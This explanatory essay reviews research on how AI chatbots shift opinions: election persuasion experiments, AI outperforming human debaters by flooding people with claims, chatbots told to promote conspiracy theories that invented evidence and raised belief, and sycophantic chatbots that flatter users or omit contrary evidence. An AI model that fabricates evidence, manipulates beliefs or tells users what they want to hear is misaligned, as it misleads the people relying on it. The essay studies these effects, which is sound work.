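In Massachusetts, 501 people read an explanation of Question 4, a proposal to legalise and regulate psychedelics, and rated their support from 0 to 100. Those who gave ratings between 20 and 80 talked to a chatbot that argued either for or against the proposal. Strong opponents (below 20) and strong supporters (above 80) talked either to a chatbot that argued against their view or to a control chatbot.

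| Experiment | People compared | Chatbots compared | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| US presidency | 2,306 | Pro-Trump and pro-Harris | 2.9 |
| Canadian election | 766 | Pro-Poilievre and pro-Carney | 10.0 |
| Polish presidency | 523 | Pro-Nawrocki and pro-Trzaskowski | 9.9 |
| Psychedelics, middle group | 193 | For and against | 22.7 |
| Psychedelics, strong opponents | 99 | For and control | 14.8 |
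| Psychedelics, strong supporters | 209 | Against and control | 5.6 |

In the first four rows, two chatbots argued for opposite sides. If they were equally persuasive, each moved people by half the gap, which is about 11 points for the middle group in Massachusetts, 5 in Canada and Poland, and 1.5 in the United States. The last two rows show the effect of a single chatbot.

### Settled opinions or something else

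The obvious explanation is that Americans had made up their minds about Trump and Harris but not about psychedelics. A referee of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* remarked in the published peer reviews that presidential nominees are among the best-known figures in politics and that Trump is famous for inspiring strong opinions.

The ratings fit this explanation. In the United States, a statistical model that relied mostly on people's first rating explained 94% of the variation in their second, compared with about 79% in Canada and Poland. But these figures can't show that settled opinions resist persuasion, because they partly reflect how little the chatbots persuaded people. The comparison between these experiments has no separate measure of how well formed each opinion was beforehand.

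The questions also differed in breadth. Someone choosing a president may care about dozens of issues, and each conversation covered only one. Question 4 was a single issue, so an equally persuasive conversation would probably change someone's rating of it more than their rating of a candidate.

Party loyalty is another difference. A Republican can concede a point about healthcare and still prefer Trump because he is the Republican. PsyPost notes in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* that party divided opinion on psychedelics less. American voters had also heard months of campaign arguments, so a chatbot would have had less to tell them, and the Swiss referendum raised the same problem.

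The ends of the scale also limit the gap, because someone at 0 or 100 can move only one way. Suppose each chatbot can move a person 5 points towards its side if there is room. If everyone starts at 50, the two chatbots produce a gap of 10 points. If half start at 0 and half at 100, the pro-Trump chatbot can move only those at 0 and the pro-Harris chatbot only those at 100, so the gap is 5 points. This limit could halve a gap, but it could not by itself reduce one from 22.7 points to 2.9.

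The Massachusetts results also suggest that people with extreme ratings aren't always harder to move. Strong opponents moved about 15 points, at least as much as people in the middle seem to have moved in either direction, though there were only 99 strong opponents and the true figure could plausibly be from 6 to 24. Strong supporters had just as much room to move but moved less than 6 points. Perhaps many opponents had rejected psychedelics without thinking much about them, while supporters knew the subject better. The chatbot may also have had better arguments for legalisation than against it.

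A better experiment would measure how well formed people's opinions were on several single-issue questions, then have a chatbot argue with the same people about each question. That would remove most of these differences, although the chatbot would still have better arguments on some issues than on others.

### More claims, true or false

The chatbots' persuasiveness seems to have depended more on factual arguments than on tailored ones. When Lin and colleagues forbade the chatbots from using facts and evidence, the gap fell from 10 points to about 4 in Canada and 2 in Poland. Stopping the Polish chatbots from tailoring their arguments to the person made no clear difference. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) likewise found that tailored or interactive AI messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

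Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues studied this on a larger scale in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, published in *Science* in 2025 (summarised in Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025). Nearly 77,000 people had more than 91,000 conversations with 19 language models about 707 political issues. Each tenfold increase in a model's computing power added about 1.6 points to its effect, but training a model specifically to persuade made more difference. The researchers estimated that a chatbot using every technique at once could shift opinions by 16 points on average, and by 26 among people who had disagreed with it. The chatbots that supplied the most information were the most persuasive but also made the most errors.

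In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then compared AI with skilled human persuaders, including debaters and canvassers. Participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text, without being told whether their partner was human. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Some later practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. The canvassers came from a professional fundraising firm, and a typical one had held about 10,000 conversations in their career.

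| Persuader | Shift in points, compared with a non-political chat |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI (average of the first two experiments) | 13.9 |

The AI's main advantage was speed. It wrote an average of 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and message length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

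This restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims in a typical conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. People were poor at spotting falsehoods, since the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether they thought their partner had lied.

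Hackenburg and colleagues don't know why more claims persuade better. Each claim may have a small effect, or a long list may be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular person. People may also treat a long list as a sign of a strong case. In the sampling model, 37 claims for the land value tax would outnumber the ten considerations Marta already had, but not her neighbour's hundred.

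One result pointing in this direction is that the AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4 points). But these figures compare the AI with human persuaders, so we can't tell from them how far the AI moved each group.

People may also resist an AI less, as studies by Tomaino found that they argue back less against one. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, rapid messages may have given people less chance to think of objections.

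Schwarz would expect people to examine a message more closely if they suspect an agenda. Lin and colleagues told their American participants that the AI was "neutral and non-judgemental", which may have made them less suspicious. However, Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes the participants as aware that the AI would try to persuade them, so we can't be sure how suspicious they were.

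### People unsure about a conspiracy theory

If the number of claims matters more than their accuracy, a chatbot should be able to persuade people of falsehoods too. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose rating was between 25 and 75, then had a chatbot argue either for or against the theory.

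The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when the chatbot argued against it. The standard version of GPT-4o had similar effects. The average shifts were about equal in both directions, but very large shifts were more common when the chatbot argued against the theory. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against the theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

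The researchers had allowed both chatbots to invent evidence. In the next experiment, they instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Its case against the theories was about as persuasive as before, but its case for them now raised belief by only 4.6 points.

Part of the reason is that in about 15% of those conversations the chatbot did not try to argue for the theory, and sometimes it ended up arguing against it as it presented the facts. Even when it did argue for the theory, its effect was about a third smaller than that of standard GPT-4o.

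The remaining effect shows that accurate claims can mislead. A chatbot can select suspicious facts and omit their context, much as an emphasis frame stresses one side of an issue. Checking each claim separately would not reveal the problem.

The final experiment used newer models, which were again allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when they argued for a theory. GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued the other side, and belief fell by 14 points among people who talked to it. The developer's choices therefore strongly affected whether the same instruction misled people.

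Corrections worked well, at least straight away. In the first experiment, after a chatbot had argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it might have lied, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19 points, to below its starting level. One participant in the second experiment rated the theory that the government spreads "chemtrails" to control behaviour at 49 initially, 99 after the chatbot argued for it and 10 after the correction.

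The correction may have worked partly because it came last, since later frames usually outweighed earlier ones in Chong and Druckman's experiments. A correction that arrives a month after the falsehood, or never reaches the person, would presumably do less good.

These results show that unsure people can change their views a lot in either direction. They can't show that unsure people change their views more than others do, because Costello and colleagues excluded firm believers and firm sceptics. Participants who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, while frequent AI users were harder to persuade. Political identity made no reliable difference.

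### How much remains months later

A participant may change a rating without changing their mind, perhaps to please the researchers or because the chatbot's claims are still fresh. Researchers can check for this by asking again later, but Lin and colleagues' supplementary material describes such a follow-up only for the US presidential experiment. Vargiu and Nai report that roughly a third of the effect remained after a month.

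That figure comes from comparing each person's later change with their immediate change. A direct comparison between people who had talked to the pro-Trump and pro-Harris chatbots suggests that less of the effect lasted. About 26% of the original gap between the two groups remained, which was less than one point and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. This doesn't show that the effect had vanished, because nearly one in six participants had not returned and an effect this small is hard to detect anyway.

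Hackenburg and colleagues followed up after a longer interval of five to ten months. In September 2026, they contacted participants from their comparison of AI and human persuaders, and 2,782 of them rated the policy proposals again. In the conversations covered by this follow-up, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

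Hackenburg and colleagues argue that inattention or politeness can't easily explain an effect that lasts for months. This argument is reasonable, but it applies only to the 1.9 points that lasted. The other 11 points may have come from politeness or from real changes of opinion that faded.

The sampling model predicts some fading even if people answered honestly both times, because the AI's claims would no longer be fresh in their minds. On that account, the first answer was sincere but expressed a constructed preference rather than a settled one.

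People in Costello and colleagues' last experiment were also more careful about what they would say in public than about what they told the researchers. Before and after the conversation, they wrote a social media post about their theory and said how likely they would be to share it. When the chatbot had argued against the theory, the proportion of people willing to share a post supporting it fell by about 24 percentage points. When Claude, Gemini or Grok had argued for it, that proportion rose by only 4 to 9 points, and none of these increases was statistically clear. People may have found the theory more believable without being sure enough to support it publicly.

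### Signing without a change of mind

People can change what they do without changing their opinion, although behaviour seems like a better test than ratings. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested both opinions and behaviour in 14,779 British adults, using eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to visit a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

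Compared with a non-political chat, talking to a persuasive chatbot raised the share of participants who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. These effects are large compared with those in framing research, where Amsalem and Zoizner found negligible effects on behaviour. In the second experiment, support for the petitions rose by only 0.15 standard deviations, below the conventional threshold for a small effect.

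The researchers then looked at whether the methods that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the first experiment's 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type, and 0.18 across the second's eight persuasion strategies. Neither correlation was statistically significant. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but produced the fewest extra signatures of the eight strategies.

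These correlations compare methods, so they don't show whether individuals who changed their minds were more likely to sign. They are also imprecise, because with 15 methods a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The eight strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, which makes a relationship harder to detect.

A further analysis supports the distinction better. The chatbots changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, but increased signatures mainly among people who already supported it. If Marta already favours a land value tax, a chatbot can get her to sign a petition for it without changing her view. Her signature is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot persuaded her of anything, and a campaign that only wants signatures may do best to look for people who already agree.

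The chatbots' effect on one-off actions may not last either. In a separate experiment, Hackenburg's team gave people £1 and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. A conversation with an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the professional canvassers. When the researchers gave them another £1 about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on what they donated.

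### Outside a paid survey

In all these studies, researchers recruited participants and gave them a chatbot to talk to. In the comparison with human persuaders, a typical conversation about policy lasted 14 minutes. Few campaigns get that much attention from a voter. A referee for Lin and colleagues' paper warned that people who agree to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to new arguments than most, and that distraction and cynicism would weaken the effect in a real campaign.

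The participants also heard from only one persuader at a time, with no second chatbot arguing back during the conversation. Framing effects shrink when a strong opposing frame is present, and voters outside an experiment can look up the other side or stop reading.

A persuasive chatbot's effect on the few people who talk to it can be tiny when averaged across the electorate. Suppose a chatbot shifts opinions by 10 points, and one voter in a hundred talks to it. The average shift is then 0.1 points on the day and, if a third of it lasts, about 0.03 points a month later. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that exposure may matter more than persuasiveness for mass influence. Repeated conversations might sustain or increase the effect, but their experiments did not test this.

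Campaigns can also contact voters who haven't sought out a chatbot. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, some reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with voters, and hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. Marta would probably ignore an invitation to spend 14 minutes discussing the land value tax with a campaign's chatbot. But she might well ask the chatbot she already uses what the tax is, and if its developer had told it to favour one side, it could try to persuade her in a conversation she had started.

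## Chatbots that agree with the user

A chatbot can change people's opinions even when its developer has no side to promote. Many chatbots tend to agree with the user, and this can turn a slight leaning into a firm opinion, whichever way the user leans.

### How a slight lean grows

Suppose Marta thinks there is a 55% chance that a land value tax would be good for her city. She asks a chatbot, "Wouldn't a land value tax get those empty lots built on?" It replies that she has a good point and gives her three reasons to support the tax. Her colleague Tom puts the chance at 45%. He asks the same chatbot, "Wouldn't a land value tax be hard on pensioners with big gardens?" It gives him three reasons to oppose the tax.

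Both take the reply as the view of a well-informed outsider. Bayes' rule tells them how much such a view should count:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this reply if the tax is good ÷ chance of this reply if the tax is bad)

Marta assumes the chatbot is three times as likely to support the tax if it is a good policy as if it is a bad one. A supportive reply therefore raises her odds that the policy is good from 55:45 to 165:45, a probability of 79%. Tom makes the matching assumption about a reply against the tax. If they each ask again and treat the second reply the same way, they end up very confident of opposite conclusions.

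| | Marta | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 55% | 45% |
| After one agreeing reply | 79% | 21% |
| After two | 92% | 8% |

But the chatbot would have agreed with Marta whether the tax was good or bad, so the two chances in the formula are equal, their ratio is 1, and she should still be at 55%. The chatbot's reasons may be true and new to her, but she would have got reasons against the tax if she had phrased her question like Tom's. The step from 79% to 92% would be doubtful even with an impartial adviser, because repeating an opinion adds little evidence.

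On the same assumption, a chatbot that always argued for the tax would move both people toward it, Marta to 79% and Tom to 71%, slightly closer together than they started. The agreeing chatbot leaves them 57 points apart after one reply, though their average is still 50%.

A chatbot can agree with Marta even if she never states her opinion. *AI Pandering* (2026), a preprint, tested ChatGPT and Grok with simulated users who had political personas but never stated their ideology. The chatbots still adjusted to them in conversations about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety.

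Marta is also unlikely to find out what the chatbot told Tom. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) points out that people who flatter others often do so in front of witnesses, who may ridicule it, while a chatbot's flattery usually has no witnesses. Marta could check by asking Tom's question in a new conversation. If the chatbot agrees with him too, she should ignore its verdict and consider only its reasons.

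### Surer of the wrong rule

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, worked out what happens to someone who reasons perfectly but wrongly assumes that a chatbot's examples are a fair sample. The person has some evidence d₀ and states a hypothesis. The chatbot then picks its next example, d₁, as though that hypothesis were true. If people state each hypothesis as often as their evidence warrants, then for any hypothesis h,

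average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀).

For example, suppose 100 people all start at 55%. Of these, 55 tell the chatbot they favour the tax and 45 tell it they don't, and its reply agrees with them three times out of four. About 53 people get a reply in favour and rise to 79%, while 47 get one against and fall to 29%. The average is still 55%, so the group is no closer to the truth, but everyone is more certain than before. Over a longer conversation, each person's belief converges on whatever they first proposed.

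In February 2026, Kartik Chandra's team at MIT also published a formal argument that even a perfectly rational person can end up deluded this way, according to United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket*.

Batista and Griffiths, at Princeton, tested the prediction on 557 people with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them. The rule was "three even numbers", but a natural first guess is "numbers that go up by two". Participants stated a guess, rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right, and got another example from a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. They made three guesses in all.

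| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sequences that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on examples | 5.9% | +5.4 |

If someone guesses that the rule is "up by two", a chatbot that chooses examples to fit the guess might show them 8, 10, 12. This sequence follows the true rule, so the chatbot has said nothing false. But it has left out sequences like 2, 8, 14, which would have shown them that the guess was too narrow.

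The chatbot with no special instructions did about as badly as the one built to confirm. Its users became a little more confident, and few found the rule. Praise doesn't seem to have been the problem, because 11.8% of people found the rule with another chatbot told to make them feel intelligent.

The difference in discovery between the confirming and contradicting chatbots could be due to chance. The researchers had not planned to compare random examples with the standard chatbot, although that gap is too large to be due to chance. The standard chatbot's examples also may not have come from a tendency to agree with the user. The sequence 8, 10, 12 is an obvious example to give after 2, 4, 6, and Batista and Griffiths list several possible causes besides that tendency.

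### Advice about quarrels

Many people now ask chatbots for personal advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran three experiments on such advice with 2,405 people. Their paper, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, appeared in *Science* in March 2026.

In two of the experiments, people imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where posters ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum users had decided the poster was in the wrong. Participants read a reply that either endorsed the poster's actions or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or did not. Participants in all three experiments then rated how much they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising, on seven-point scales.

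| Experiment | Difference in feeling in the right | Difference in willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's style | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, varying its stated source | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Participant's own conflict | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The chatbot's replies also affected what people wrote to the other person in the dispute. Among those who read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who read an agreeing one.

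These judgments did not depend on whether the reply was warm or machine-like, or on whether participants believed a human had written it. Participants often described the agreeing chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest". The effect was larger among those who thought the adviser was objective, as we would expect if people treat the reply as independent support.

The gap was smallest for people's own conflicts, perhaps because they held firmer views about a quarrel they had lived through than about a stranger's. But a live conversation also differs from a written reply in many other ways.

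The experiments had no neutral reply, so we can't tell how much of each gap came from agreement. The disapproving replies may have lowered people's opinion of themselves more than the agreeing ones raised it. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval. Participants also rated themselves only after getting the reply, so the experiments don't show that anyone's existing view hardened. In the preprint of the same study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they asked about ambiguous conflicts to leave room for beliefs to change, but they did not measure whether participants' opinions were malleable.

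### Political opinions before and after

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) recorded people's opinions before they talked to a chatbot, in three experiments with 3,285 Americans reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 people rated their support for gun control and their certainty about it. They then talked briefly with a GPT-4o chatbot that validated their view, questioned it, had no special instructions, or talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

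People who talked to the validating chatbots became more extreme and more certain, while those who talked to the questioning ones became less extreme and less certain. Participants saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the questioning ones as highly biased.

In the third experiment, some chatbots supplied facts and others only validated the user or disagreed. It was mainly one-sided facts that changed how extreme and certain users' views were, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable. This fits the puzzle result, where the choice of examples mattered more than praise.

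A chatbot that agrees with a person may change their opinion less than one that disagrees. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people in Britain discuss topics such as space exploration with a version of GPT-5 that took a side at random. People trusted the chatbot more and found it more persuasive when it shared their opinion, but they changed their opinions more when it disagreed.

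Part of that pattern may be an artefact, because someone whose first answer happens to be unusually high will tend to give a lower one the second time, even without a conversation. The study would count that drop as movement towards a chatbot that disagrees and away from one that agrees, and it had no group without a chatbot to correct for this. The study also measured people's positions but not how certain they were, so someone who stayed at "slightly in favour" but became sure of it would appear unchanged.

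### When an agreeing chatbot made people more moderate

The strongest evidence against the simple story comes from Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). They gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, which included investing money, sharing it with a stranger and forecasting the stock market. For each task, participants said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or didn't before deciding.

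The chatbot was sycophantic. On average, it gave 63% more arguments for a person's lean than against it, and its language was agreeable and flattering in all 30 tasks. Yet after chatting with it, people who leaned opposite ways made choices 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those of people who had no chat. Instructing the chatbot to agree even more shrank this moderating effect, but people still ended up no further apart than those who had no chat. Of the 249 researchers surveyed about the experiment, 82% wrongly predicted that the chatbot would drive people apart.

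Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's information outweighed its bias. People who used it were more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. They also became more confident, both on those tasks and on tasks that depended on taste, so a rise in confidence is not always a sign of harm.

Under the sampling model of survey answers, a biased reply could make people's opinions more moderate. Suppose Marta has thought of only two considerations, both for the tax, and the chatbot gives her five more for it and three against. The share in favour falls from 100% to 70%, because she now has seven for and three against. If she had started with six on each side, the same reply would have raised the share from 50% to 55%. A reply pulls people towards its own mix, here five in eight, so it strengthens opinions that are less one-sided than the reply and moderates those that are more one-sided.

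This would make a slight lean the opinion most likely to harden, but it would harden only a little. Marta could go from 55% to 92% only if the replies were almost entirely one-sided, or if she counted the chatbot's verdict as evidence in addition to its reasons.

The result is also more consistent with the political experiments than it first seems. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, Rathje's team found no effect from standard chatbots, only from some that the team had instructed to agree or disagree. The usual level of sycophancy may therefore do little in a single conversation, while a higher level can do harm. But facts and arithmetic help with most of the 30 tasks, and people may treat a chatbot's counterarguments differently when the subject is abortion or a family member.

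### What the studies measured beforehand

None of these studies fully measured how well formed an opinion was before the chatbot agreed with it. Cheng's team took no rating beforehand. Conlon and Schwardmann recorded which way people leaned but not how strongly, and Eder's team recorded people's positions.

Rathje's team came closest to measuring attitude strength by asking people how certain they were, but certainty is only one part of it. The main findings compare types of chatbot, so they don't show whether people who began unsure changed their views more than people who began sure. Many Americans also already have firm views on gun control and abortion, so these experiments are a poor test of how chatbots affect barely formed views.

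In the number puzzle, by contrast, everyone had formed their belief about the rule only moments before rating their confidence in it. The experiment therefore shows what selective examples can do to a new belief, but it includes no established beliefs for comparison.

### Open agreement and selective emphasis

Researchers use "sycophancy" for several kinds of behaviour. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted them by what the chatbot favoured and how openly it did so. The table shows how many papers covered each kind, and some covered several.

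| What the chatbot favours | Openly | By framing, omission or tone |
|---|---|---|
| A factual claim or line of reasoning | 44 | 11 |
| An opinion or preference | 30 | 16 |
| The user's abilities or character | 12 | 1 |
| The user's feelings | 11 | 5 |

The chatbot could agree with Marta openly by telling her that she is right about the tax. It could also agree without saying so, by answering her question with a short history of land taxes that describes the towns where they worked and omits the towns that gave them up. Every sentence in that history might be true. This is an emphasis frame, but Marta unwittingly chose it herself by the way she asked.

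Sycophancy is harder to notice when it is less open. In a study by Yuan Sun and Ting Wang, described in the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?*, people discussed self-driving cars with chatbots that either kept to a position or gradually adopted the user's. People grew suspicious when a chatbot changed its position and also complimented them, but often found it more authentic when it changed its position in a neutral tone. This shift gained the chatbot trust, but participants' own attitudes to the cars stayed largely the same, according to Conlon and Schwardmann.

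Judging by Rathje's third experiment and the number puzzle, selective facts probably affect opinions more than compliments do. But most research has studied open agreement, especially on factual questions, where it is easy to check whether the chatbot abandoned a correct answer. A developer could greatly reduce open agreement and still have a chatbot that gives Marta and Tom different halves of the evidence.

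### Why chatbots agree

Chatbots agree with users partly because of how they are trained. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues linked the behaviour to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In Batista and Griffiths' summary of the argument, models learn to agree with people because agreement gets higher ratings.

A mild preference among raters can have a large effect on a chatbot. Suppose two replies are otherwise equally good, but one agrees with the user and 60% of raters prefer it. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model will score that reply about 0.4 points higher, because ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.4. A chatbot trained only to maximise its score would then choose the agreeing reply every time, rather than 60% of the time. Raters often have no settled preference between two replies, so a little agreement may be enough to determine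 which one they choose.

Users reward agreement too. In Cheng's experiments, people rated agreeing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more inclined to return to the chatbot for similar questions. But they were comparing it with a chatbot that told them they were in the wrong. When Conlon and Schwardmann compared ordinary sycophancy with a stronger version, people found the stronger version less useful and less enjoyable. Developers may therefore have a commercial reason to make chatbots agreeable, but not to keep making them more agreeable.

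Memory can make the problem worse, because a chatbot that stores details about Marta has more to agree with. Shomik Jain and colleagues at MIT and Penn State collected two weeks of ordinary conversations from 38 people, about 90 queries each, and tested five models with and without that history. MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* reports that the history made four of the five models more agreeable when giving personal advice. A condensed user profile, which many newer systems keep in memory, had the largest effect.

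Some models also became more agreeable after long made-up conversations that revealed nothing about the user, so length alone may matter. When explaining political topics, however, the models mirrored a person's views more only if the conversation history revealed them. Participants said the models inferred their views correctly about half the time. A wrong inference could give someone arguments for a position they don't hold, which would be closer to accidental persuasion than to sycophancy.

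### How much current chatbots agree

Cheng's team tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, and reported that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. That figure seems to be the average of three gaps in percentage points. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's action 48 points more often than human advisers, who endorsed it 39% of the time. The models also sided with 51% of the Reddit posters whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and endorsed 47% of actions that involved things like deception or lawbreaking.

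The Reddit figure exaggerates the contrast with humans, because the researchers picked only posts that the forum had condemned. That sets the human rate at zero, although any one reader might have sided with the poster. The models still sided with the poster half the time, which is striking.

Newer models are not clearly more or less sycophantic than older ones. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported changes to reduce sycophancy, but Ye and colleagues say the model remained substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT, a test based on personal advice. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard opening messages to 54 models from eight companies. By their measure, the chatbot in their experiment was typical of the market, and models were not becoming steadily more sycophantic over time. Their comparison, published in May 2026, doesn't cover models released since.

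A model's sycophancy ranking depends on what the test measures. Gemini was the least sycophantic model on ELEPHANT but the most sycophantic on SycEval, which checks whether models change a factual answer when a user disputes it. A chatbot may disagree with a user about a friend's behaviour but give way on arithmetic, or the reverse.

### When agreeing is reasonable

A good adviser sometimes defers to the user, and so should a chatbot. If a city planner who has spent years on land taxes disputes a claim about them, her disagreement is evidence that the claim is wrong. Ye and colleagues describe a definition of sycophancy by Atwell and colleagues that allows for this. A model is sycophantic only if it moves further towards the user's position than a rational reasoner would on the same evidence.

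Deference makes even more sense on matters of taste. If Marta is choosing between green and blue for her kitchen and slightly prefers green, that preference is the most relevant fact available. A chatbot that helps her see why she likes green may also help form the preference, but there is no correct answer for it to lead her away from. Batista and Griffiths also accept that matching the user is often right in creative work. They worry more about cases between taste and fact, such as asking for a second opinion, where the user wants a view that doesn't depend on their own.

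People who are upset may need support before they need criticism. Du and colleagues distinguish empathy, which involves understanding another person's situation and feelings, from sycophancy, which only imitates empathy to please. That distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot because it has no motives of its own to inspect. The 106 experts whom Ye and colleagues surveyed were also divided on this distinction. They generally counted flattery as sycophantic, but not softened feedback or a reassuring tone.

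Chatbots may be able to support users without giving one-sided advice. In Cheng's experiments, the content of a reply had a large effect on how right people felt, but a warm style had none. Replies that agreed with the user were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. If Marta has quarrelled with her sister, a chatbot can acknowledge that Marta is hurt and still ask how her sister might see the quarrel.

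## Deliberative polls and which opinion counts as a person's own

A chatbot that agrees with Marta gives her few arguments for the other side. A deliberative poll gives people arguments from several sides, time to think and others to discuss the issue with, then asks for their opinions again. The opinion someone holds afterwards is called a considered opinion. Organisers hope these opinions show what the public would think if everyone had a proper chance to study the issue.

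### A long weekend in Dallas

Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, report on America in One Room, a deliberative poll that took place in Dallas in September 2019. It had six steps:

1. The organisers recruited a random sample of 526 registered voters from around the United States, along with a control group of 844 who stayed at home.
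2. Everyone rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). The proposals covered immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy.
3. The participants received briefing papers and short videos with the strongest arguments for and against each proposal. Experts with opposing views and an advisory committee had checked the papers for balance.
4. They discussed the proposals in randomly assigned groups of about 13, each with a moderator trained not to hint at their own views.
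5. Each group agreed on questions, which its members put to panels of experts who disagreed with one another.
6. On the last day, the participants filled in the same questionnaire again in private. The control group also answered again at around that time.

Nobody had to reach agreement or vote by a show of hands, so the organisers could see how each person's opinion had changed.

Democrats and Republicans started far apart on 26 of the 47 proposals. On each of these, at least 15% of Democrats had chosen one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans had chosen the other. Some of the shifts over the weekend were very large.

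| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the US | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Give every newborn a government savings bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |

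The control group's answers hardly changed. Among the participants, the two parties' average ratings moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals.

People who had started at 0 or 10 also moved a long way. Republicans who had given the trade agreement a 0 gave it an average of 5 afterwards. Some of this movement would happen in any second survey, because someone at 0 can only move up. But people in the control group had the same room to move, and compared with them, participants with extreme ratings still moved closer together on all 26 proposals. Fishkin and colleagues suspect that many of these participants had never seriously considered the other side's arguments, which may be why their ratings were extreme.

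The briefing alone probably would not have had this effect. In earlier deliberative polls that separated the briefing from the discussion, people who received only the briefing changed their opinions little or not at all.

### Ten months later

Most of the change did not last. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) combined each person's answers on the 26 proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the participants' average fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend but had risen back to 4.01 by July 2020. On the economy, it rose from 4.26 to 4.79, then fell to 4.34. Compared with the control group, the participants showed no clear lasting change in their policy views overall.

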